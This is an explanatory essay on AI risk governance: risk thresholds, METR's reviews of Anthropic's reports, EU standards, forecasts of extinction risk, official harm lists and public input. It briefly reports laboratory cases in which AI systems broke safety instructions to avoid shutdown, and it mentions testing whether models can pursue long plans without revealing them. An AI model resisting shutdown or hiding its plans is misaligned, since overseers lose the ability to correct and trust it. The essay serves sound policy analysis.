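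Limited capability is a good reason to call a risk low, but it stops applying as models improve, and relying on it requires tests that can still detect improvement. Anthropic, as quoted by Axios, was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

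### Who sets the limit

Even strong evidence that a risk is low doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. In February, Anthropic made that second judgment itself, writing that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying in business at the frontier let it do a number of potentially beneficial things. So the same company estimated the risk, weighed it against the benefits, and decided on society's behalf that it was worth taking.

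Anthropic can also change its own limits. The August report lists revisions to two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's current scaling policy abandons the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when the science is changing, but it weakens a limit meant to bind a company when keeping to it is expensive.

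Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a more explicit approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Most developers set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues would first set a limit on acceptable risk and then work out which capabilities would push risk past it. They think risk estimates are still too unreliable for companies to base release decisions on them directly, so companies should mostly rely on the resulting capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk limit.

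SaferAI, a French non-profit, develops the same idea into a fuller procedure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, asks developers to state a risk tolerance and translate it into paired indicators. One measures danger, such as a score on a hacking test, and the other measures protection, such as how well safeguards resist attack. If the danger indicator passes a set level, the developer must stop unless the protection indicator reaches a matching level.

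An example with invented numbers shows what such a limit implies. Suppose a society decides that an AI model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that analysts expect 10 attempts a year. If u is the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success, then

10 × u ≤ 1/10,000, so u ≤ 1/100,000.

The 10 attempts and any value of u that testers come up with for a real model are estimates, which better evidence could correct. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a choice, and so is defining it by attacks that kill 1,000 people. The 1 in 100,000 follows by arithmetic.

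The estimates are hard to make. A tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to show by direct trial, with 95% confidence, that a success rate is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can run that experiment on mass murder, so assessors have to combine partial tests with expert opinion. The formula also holds only if the model doesn't encourage more people to try. If an attempt without AI help succeeds one time in 1,000, one extra attempt each year would add ten times the permitted risk, even if the model made no attacker more competent.

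Choosing a limit is no easier. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based that figure on the risk society had tolerated around the refineries and gas stores of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. The hypothetical AI limit allows ten times as many expected deaths, and it applies to only one model. If twenty models each used up the whole allowance, the combined chance would be about 1 in 500 a year. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledges this problem by discussing both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the risk if every developer behaved as it does.

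Critics object both to the numbers and to who proposes them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about tolerable harm that should be made through democratic deliberation. GovAI partly answers these critics by preferring that regulators set the numbers, but until regulators do so, a company that follows GovAI's advice still picks its own.

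### What European law delegates

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or marking exams, to reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't define what is acceptable. It leaves the detail to technical standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are national standards bodies. Developers don't have to follow these standards, but once the European Commission has endorsed one by citing it in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers.

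There is a sensible case for this. The EU has regulated machinery, toys and other products in much the same way since the 1980s. Parliament sets the aims, and engineers who know the products work out how to meet them. Standards are also easier to revise than statutes, which matters for a technology that changes every few months.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*, object that AI standards must address questions such as what fairness requires. If standards bodies answer these questions, they make political decisions in a technical setting that tends to exclude the public. If they avoid them, each developer will decide for itself. Laux and colleagues would have standards require companies to test and disclose the relevant facts, so that the people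 affected can argue about them. The membership of the committees is a further concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of the 143 members it identified on the main AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies. That doesn't prove the standards are lax, and companies employ many of the people who understand the systems. Their expertise is a much better reason to let the committee design a test than to let it decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

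For general-purpose models such as Claude, the Act relies on a code of practice until standards exist. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to define and justify their own criteria for accepting large-scale risks, and to go ahead only if the risks meet those criteria. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code thus lets companies set the initial limit on acceptable risk, though they have to defend it to a regulator.

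The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The acceptability rule for high-risk systems was due to start the same month. In May, however, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and governments agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical committees were late with the standards.

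### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

Limits on risk are useful only if somebody can tell whether a system exceeds them. This is hardest to tell for the risk of human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that published estimates of that risk from AI have no sound basis. One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as a car insurer does, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything much like it. Another is to derive it from a well-tested theory, and no such theory exists for AI extinction. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that looks precise because it is expressed as a number.

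Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions doesn't make these guesses reliable, because forecasts of very rare events are almost impossible to check. If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the forecaster may have been far too pessimistic, but there would be a 37% chance of the same result even if the forecasts were exactly right. They conclude that governments shouldn't use such figures to justify burdensome restrictions, and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

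Defenders of forecasting reply that people still make the judgement when they refuse to state it. A government that ignores a danger is acting as if the danger were small, and stating a number lets others see and challenge that assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander argues more generally in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a probability is a concise way to say how strongly someone believes something, even when there is nothing to count. This is a good reason to state probabilities, but it doesn't show that any particular one is accurate.

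The Forecasting Research Institute has the most systematic results. In 2022 it paid 80 experts on various global threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, to make predictions and try to persuade one another. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. If a government set its limit at 1%, whether it had to act would depend on which group's estimate it used.

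The institute later checked the forecasts that had come due, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. They had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. People who did better on the short-range questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The misses are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress, but faster progress doesn't imply any particular chance of extinction, so a government can't use these results to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates.

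Anthropic's rating of "low" risk also depends on personal judgement. But some of its premises are about what models can do now, such as whether a model can carry out a long plan without revealing it, and outsiders with enough access can test those premises.

### How much evidence before acting

If the probabilities are this uncertain, governments have to decide whether to wait for better ones, a predicament the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, addressed it in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), where they argue that policy should draw on scientific understanding and speed up the production of evidence. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers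 who look for flaws. They also recognise that what counts as evidence varies between policy fields.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell are more suspicious of the slogan. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that a high standard of proof for regulation leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. New and diffuse harms leave little evidence at first, and AI companies control much of the evidence that exists. They point to the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that everyone who makes it today is stalling. Tobacco's critics also had much firmer data on deaths than anyone has on AI catastrophe.

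The remaining disagreement is largely about which mistake to fear more. Bommasani and colleagues worry about policy built on hype, while Casper and colleagues worry about harm that goes unregulated while researchers wait for proof. They agree that governments shouldn't simply wait for evidence. Casper and colleagues say the first aim of regulation should be to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 ways to do it, several of which overlap with the other paper's proposals. Such rules are easier to justify on thin evidence than a ban, because they do less harm if the danger proves small.

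METR's reviews show how much currently depends on a company's consent. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic voluntarily agreed to much better terms. It supplied extensive private data and gave METR the right to reveal whether the company had redacted anything.

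## Official lists of AI harms

Anthropic chose which dangers its August assessment covered. Governments and international bodies draw up their own lists, which influence what testers look for, what agencies buy and what researchers can get funding to study. Britain, the United States, China and an international group of scientists all treat AI as a source of serious risk, but they disagree about whether to list discrimination, falsehood and political dissent.

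### Two lists from overlapping experts

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The writers have full discretion over the content, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps run the project.

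The 2025 edition sorted harms by the strength of the evidence. It classed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs, unreliability and privacy violations as "already well established". Evidence of large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI was "gradually emerging". Some of the experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within a few years.

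*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but kept scams and sexual images, although the evidence for those had been no more settled than the evidence for bias. Bengio and colleagues explain that a careful synthesis helps most where uncertainty is high, and that a new UN panel would cover broader concerns. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not select harms by the strength of the evidence.

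Bengio and colleagues aim to recommend no policies, and they mostly succeed. For example, they explain that openly released models help researchers with few resources and can't be recalled, but they don't say whether governments should restrict such models. The choice of topics can still influence policy. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warned that a narrow scope could amount to "an implicit prioritization of advanced AI risks" and frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. Ireland's representative had already complained that an interim version of Bengio and colleagues' report was too negative.

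The obvious model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments. Approval makes it hard for those governments to disown the findings, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget and colleagues note that critics also accuse the IPCC of making optimistic predictions to reach compromise. The government nominees who advise Bengio give only technical feedback, so the AI report is faster and more independent, but governments can ignore it more easily.

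The UN panel is also independent of governments, although governments chose its members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a bigger role and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

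Some countries contested even the appointments to the United Nations' AI panel. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2 in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and resources) as a "core issue". The panel published a brief on capacity-building in November, though the Assembly's resolution had already stressed the subject.

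The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers much that Bengio and colleagues had left out, including the environment, privacy and children's rights. One example concerns Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides. The Assembly's resolution forbids the panel to consider military AI, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons regardless of how dangerous they are.

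Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least two other panel members advised on his 2026 report. The two documents came out five months apart. Their lists differ mainly because the experts were answering different questions, and there is no sign that Bengio changed his mind about the evidence in between.

### Britain and America change the remit

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and some research on wider social effects did continue. That December, its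 researchers and others published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

The American change was more openly political. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in rivals' systems. *Wired* had reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added the goal of reducing "ideological bias".

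The American list of AI harms still included foreign falsehoods. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

In July 2025, two months before that report, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency,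 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023.

Conservatives have a serious case for these changes. A test of bias depends on a definition of fairness, and people disagree about whether fairness means the same rules for everyone or similar results for each group. A test that assumes the second definition and reports its result as a safety score is not neutral. Labelling something misinformation carries a similar danger. In early 2021 Facebook removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made, then reversed the policy within months, when scientists and officials began to take a laboratory origin more seriously. In 2024 Google suspended its Gemini model's images of people after it drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse, apparently because of an over-broad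 instruction to show variety.

Survey evidence supports part of this case. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. The study measured how people perceived the answers, so it can't show which were wrong.

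Critics reply that the order imposes an ideology of its own. It calls DEI a destructive ideology and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI, although social scientists study both and dispute how much they explain. Suppose a federal employee asks a model why many Black American families own less property than white families. A truthful answer would mention that federal housing agencies in the 1930s marked Black neighbourhoods as poor risks for mortgages, which many people would call systemic racism. A defender of the order can say that it only forbids developers to slant answers on purpose, which would allow this answer. But a company worried about losing its contract might train its model to avoid the subject.

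The critics are right about the order's wording, and the conservatives are right that the earlier lists also contained value judgements. Deleting a topic doesn't make an assessment neutral, because it implies the harm isn't worth measuring. If the old bias tests assumed a contested view of fairness, assessors could state that assumption or report results under several views, as Dung suggested for alignment research.

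American news coverage shows a similar political divide over which harms matter. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles from six countries and used a language model to sort the harms the articles described. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about socioeconomic and environmental harm. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

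Neutrality has proved harder to check than to demand. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance relies largely on vendors' documents and a way for users to report bad answers, and it sets no passing score for truthfulness. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) call the ways of verifying objectivity "poorly defined" and propose replacing gut estimates of risk with 64 observable factors. That could make assessors' scores agree more often, but someone still has to choose the factors. The paper's factors include past incidents of bias and the number of demographic groups affected, which are close to the concerns the White House wanted removed from the federal guide.

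Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what the government now tests for. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. NIST (2026) still consults the public on technical security, and in November it invited comments on a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, which its bulletin calls "Super Intelligence" systems.

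### Political harm with a pass mark

China publishes its tests in much more detail. Its national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and replaced technical guidance from 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services.

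The standard sets these minimum tests for a model's answers:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, so developers can't pass it by making a model refuse everything political. XSTest, part of HELM Safety, tests for over-refusal in much the same way.

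The test can measure a model's pass rate fairly precisely. If the true rate is 90%, a random sample of 1,000 questions will usually give a result within two percentage points of it. With clear instructions, trained graders could probably also agree on which answers damage the national image as the government understands it. But neither precise results nor agreement among graders would show that criticising the government hurts anyone, because the test measures how well a model complies with the state's decision to treat such criticism as a harm.

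The pass marks also contain a hidden judgement about severity. If a developer includes only the minimum number of terrorism questions, they make up 50 of the 2,000 content questions and 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse. A model that failed all of these but got everything else right would score about 97.5% on the first test and 96% on the second, and would probably pass both.

China's standard still lists discrimination, including by ethnicity, sex, age and health, while Britain moved its institute's focus away from bias and the White House cut DEI from its plans. Chinese officials also worry about extreme risks, and their *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) discusses loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Authoritarian and democratic governments therefore share several concerns and differ most over speech. People in a democracy can at least criticise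 the list and vote out the government that wrote it.

### Whose idea of safety?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson objected to treating safety as a technical problem for AI developers to solve. They argued that no group of experts, especially not technologists alone, should decide which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow. Nelson later became a senior adviser to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

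In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues look at how one group of experts gained influence. They describe a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They trace how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforced one another and helped members get jobs in companies and government. This is useful evidence about why some dangers got money and attention early, but not about how likely those dangers are.

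In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven movements descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most tasks. The movements that form the acronym are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a radically transformed human future. Gebru and Torres argue that both the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction serve the pursuit of AGI and draw attention away from the people AI already harms.

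Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruism movement, replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree on fundamental matters, including whether anyone should build AGI at all. The history also can't settle whether the danger is real, because the truth of a warning doesn't depend on how admirable its source is. If the history shows that people would have held a belief whatever the evidence, that is a reason to check the evidence independently. The UN panel, whose members work in many fields and countries, also reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Those experiments may be poor guides to real use, but critics can show that by examining the experiments themselves.

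Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. They say that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify the conditions in which it should work, and they recommend building narrower systems. This argument is close to Khlaaf's objection to assessing models outside a specific setting, and people who fear extinction from AI could accept it.

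Safety researchers have also answered the complaint about distraction. Bengio argued in a 2024 essay that society should deal with present harms and catastrophic risks together. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found that much of the field works on practical problems, such as making systems robust and understandable. In experiments with 10,800 people, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about public concern, but it doesn't show how funders and ministers divide their money and time.

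### Asking the public

If no group of experts should decide alone, ordinary people could help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. They cast more than 38,000 votes on short statements and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support across groups into principles and trained a small model on them.

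About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues reported that the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than a comparison model in nine social categories and did about as well on language and mathematics.

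The organisers still made many of the decisions. They picked the country, wrote the first statements, removed some of the participants' contributions and kept only ideas with wide agreement. That last rule excluded both a statement that AI shouldn't be trained on DEI principles and one that AI should correct historical injustices, so the exercise left out the dispute that now divides American policy. The organisers let participants say how a chatbot should behave but didn't ask them whether Anthropic should build more powerful ones.

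Some exercises give the public more control. In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology began holding in the 1980s, the board set the topic, but a panel of around 15 citizens wrote the questions, helped choose the experts who answered them and then drafted its own recommendations. A panel that small can't represent a country statistically, though its members can learn enough to challenge a specialist.
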